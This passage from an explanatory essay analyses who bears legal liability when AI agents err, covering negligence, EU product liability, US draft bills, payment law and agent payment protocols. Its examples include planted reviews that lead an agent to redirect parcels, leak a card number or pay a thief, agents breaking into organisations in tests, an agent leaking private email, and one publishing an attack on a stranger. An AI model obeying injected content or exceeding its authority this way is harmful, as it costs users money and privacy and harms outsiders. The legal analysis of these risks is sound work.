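Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises the same worry about users in a comment below McCarthy's article. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against the maker of software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats. The brokers had apparently operated the software, but its maker gave them continuing help. Courts may therefore look closely at how much an agent's maker does during each task, which would make the outcome hard to predict.

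### Negligence and the autonomy defence

If the agent orders ten bags instead of one, the user first has to know whether the order is binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed its actions. The Act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a shop's software if the shop gave no chance to correct them, but it refers to the person's own mistakes and may not cover an agent's. In the EU, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, although they may have to pay the return postage. A European pet shop that expects to take back nine bags therefore has a reason to question the order before shipping it.

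Any of the companies can be sued for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone. Under California's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee sets out, people are liable for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person was also careless. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test of reasonable care into a formula, under which a party is careless if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The pet shop's $6,000 login check would have prevented $36,000 of losses, so on the invented figures leaving it out looks careless.

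The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers model developers, browser vendors that adapt the model, and businesses or private users that run the agent. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026 (Baker Botts, 2026).

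California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* stops a defendant from blaming an AI's autonomy, but the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that others were at fault. If an attacker plants a review that causes Perplexity's Comet to redirect a customer's parcel, Perplexity can't blame Comet's autonomy, but it can blame the attacker, the shop that left the review up and the user who approved the order. Each of those arguments could be correct, and a customer who has lost $80 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to contest them.

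Negligence law has another gap that affects most agent mistakes. Courts in California and many other states usually don't award damages for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. Someone whom an agent physically injures therefore has a much better claim than someone whose agent wastes their money. Even a user with a good claim may have accepted a cap on damages in the agent's terms of service, though an outsider, such as the maintainer of a software project that an agent attacks, hasn't.

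### European product liability and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

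The Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied free of charge. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of an agentic browser can be liable as its manufacturer, and a model developer can be liable for a defective component. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either one, and the companies then have to divide the cost between themselves. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

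Two further rules suit agents well. A company's liability doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage, so a browser vendor couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the author of a planted review. Courts can also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without this rule, a claimant who can't inspect a model's training or a browser's logs would struggle to prove a defect.

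The main limitation is that the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. A family may therefore have a claim if an agent deletes its only photographs, but a company that loses the only copy of its accounts does not. The Directive excludes purely financial losses, such as the price of ten unwanted bags of dog food, and breaches of privacy, such as an agent copying an email onto another site.

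The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Recent incidents with agents, including during testing, have revived calls for a new law.

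The EU AI Act sets duties along that chain, but it mostly covers safety and documentation, not compensation. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on a model information about its capabilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The maker of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Deployers of such a system must follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

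The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordering dog food. Fines under the Act go to public authorities, not victims. A breach can still help a victim claim compensation, because the Product Liability Directive lets a court presume a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

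The pet shop has no comparable duty under either law. It isn't the browser's manufacturer, and the AI Act doesn't require it to ask for a new login when a visitor's agent changes an address.

### The American proposals of autumn 2026

The White House would rely largely on the threat of lawsuits to ensure safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

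Lawsuits can do this only if the law gives victims somebody to sue. The main hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the model should be liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, fears that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for and that existing law would hold nobody responsible. California's new rule doesn't fully address his concern, because it removes a defence without creating a new claim.

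Members of Congress have put forward several ways to fill the gap. None had become law by early December.

- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
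- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The Hawley–Murphy bill keeps a test of reasonable care, so a developer could escape liability by showing that its limits were adequate. The CLAIM Act would make the developer pay even then, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that a court would never think to ask about, such as removing a practice environment that rewards a model for guessing passwords. The developer would also have a reason to hold back a product that remains dangerous even with good precautions.

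All three proposals put the loss on the model developer, which isn't always the cheapest preventer. It can't add a login check to a pet shop's site, for example. Supporters can reply with another of Calabresi's ideas, that if nobody can tell who the cheapest preventer is, the loss should fall on whoever can most easily pay or persuade others to prevent it. A developer could charge more to browser vendors that skip confirmations, or refuse to supply them. It has much less influence over a shop, and none over someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

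The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act would also mainly help outsiders, such as organisations like those that agents broke into during the 2026 tests. These proposals may do little for the person who asked for dog food, because that person is a customer of the agent's maker.

### Payments that the user did not want

Banks and card companies already divide losses from bad payments, mostly according to whether the customer authorised the payment. For US debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer initiates, without actual authority and without benefit to the customer. If a customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, their loss is normally limited to $50, and the limit rises if they report it later.

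The definition excludes a transfer by someone the customer gave the card or login to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or colleague who exceeds their instructions. For example, a customer who lends someone a card to buy one bag must pay for all ten if that person buys ten.

The user would probably also bear the loss when an AI agent makes the payment. If a court compared the agent to a relative with a borrowed card, the exclusion would apply. If the court followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and treated the agent as a tool, the user would have made the payment personally, so it wouldn't be unauthorised. Neither result is certain, because the statute predates AI agents and differs from the CFAA.

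Whether a user can recover stolen money may depend on how the attacker used the agent. Suppose a planted review tricks the agent into revealing the user's card number, and a thief then spends $500. The thief initiated the payment without authority, so the usual protection against unauthorized payments should apply. If the review instead tricks the agent into sending the thief $500 directly, the bank can argue that the user's own tool made the payment, and the user may not get the money back.

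In the US, a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use is at most $50. But a use isn't unauthorised if the person had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder made it look as though that person had permission. A user who stores a card in an agent's account may have done that. Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This might help if a parcel was redirected, though the shop would reply that it delivered to the address on the order.

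In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer has consented to it in the way agreed with their bank. Banks must normally refund unauthorised payments quickly, and the customer is liable for at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For many online payments, the customer also has to approve a code tied to the exact amount and recipient. If the customer approves €40 for a bag, the agent can't use that approval to spend €400. Small payments and some charges to stored cards are exempt, and the code doesn't cover the delivery address.

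Card networks' rules determine which company pays for a refund. The shop usually pays for fraud in an online purchase, but the loss generally shifts to the card's issuer if the issuer verified the cardholder. This gives shops a reason to request verification and issuers a reason to do it well.

Since October 2024, when a fraudster deceives a British bank customer into transferring money, the sending and receiving banks have had to split the cost of the refund equally, up to £85,000. The sending bank knows the customer's habits and the receiving bank knows the fraudster's account, so each has information the other lacks. It is unclear whether the rule applies when the fraudster deceives only the customer's agent. Splitting refund costs between browser vendors and shops in a similar way would give both a reason to stop parcels from being redirected, although each might rely on the other to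 do it.

### How payment protocols record consent

Payment companies are trying to settle disputes over what the user wanted by keeping a record of it. In April 2025 Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which gives an agent a token, a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. The user can limit how much the agent spends, and Visa can compare a charge with the user's instructions. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed requests to show a shop that an agent is approved.

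Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from April 2025, works similarly. Mastercard registers the agents and issues tokens that link a card to a particular agent. A bank can then see that an agent made the purchase, which it couldn't tell from an ordinary stored card. The user can also cancel the agent's token without cancelling the card.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records consent in more detail. The version Google published in September 2025 uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital statements. If the user is present, the shop fixes the contents and price of the basket, and the user signs a Cart Mandate for that basket. If the user wants the agent to buy later, they first sign an Intent Mandate that sets conditions such as the product and a maximum price. A separate Payment Mandate shows the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was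 present.

Suppose the user in the dog food example signs an Intent Mandate for one bag at no more than $60. If the agent orders ten for $550, the mandate shows that the order went beyond the user's consent. Whoever accepted the order without checking it against the mandate would have trouble blaming the user. If the user had signed only "reorder dog food", the mandate would help the shop instead.

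A signature doesn't prove that the user read what they signed. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and if they had been signing mandates, each careless approval would have been good evidence against them. The protocols could therefore make disputes easier to settle while moving more losses to users. How far they do so depends on the card networks' dispute rules, because the signed record doesn't determine who pays. An agent that clicks an ordinary "Buy again" button with a stored card produces no mandate.

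### Who has a reason to check

| Rule | Who gains a reason to check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' terms of service | User | Losses the user had no way to foresee |
| Negligence, with California's bar on the autonomy defence | Any company or user that could have taken reasonable care | Most purely financial losses |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Browser vendor and model developer | Financial losses, privacy and professional data |
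| EU right to withdraw from a purchase | Shop | Usually return postage |
| Payment law and card rules | Bank, card issuer and shop | Probably purchases by an agent the user gave access to |
| CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts | Model developer | Possibly the agent's own user |

The employer will probably bear the loss of the deleted accounts folder, and it could also have prevented that loss most easily, by keeping the agent out of the folder or making a backup. With the unwanted order for ten bags, the loss is less well matched to the ability to prevent it, at least in the United States. The user bears the loss and has a reason to check the order, but the browser vendor, which could easily compare the order with the request, may lose only some goodwill.

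Browser vendors have even less reason to check for data leaks between sites. The browser is best placed to detect an agent pasting private email into another site's form, but payment rules don't apply to such leaks and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover privacy harms. People can get compensation under European data protection law, but in the United States, those who can't show a concrete injury may be unable to sue in federal court. Many people also never learn that their data leaked.

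Liability is least effective when nobody can identify the person running an agent. If someone anonymously runs an open-source agent that publishes an attack on a stranger, the stranger may have a good claim but no one to sue. The model's developer can point out that it released the model to everyone and didn't set the task. The website that hosts the attack may be immune, since US law generally protects sites from liability for what others post. The person running the agent could most easily have prevented the attack, but had no reason to if they expected to stay anonymous.
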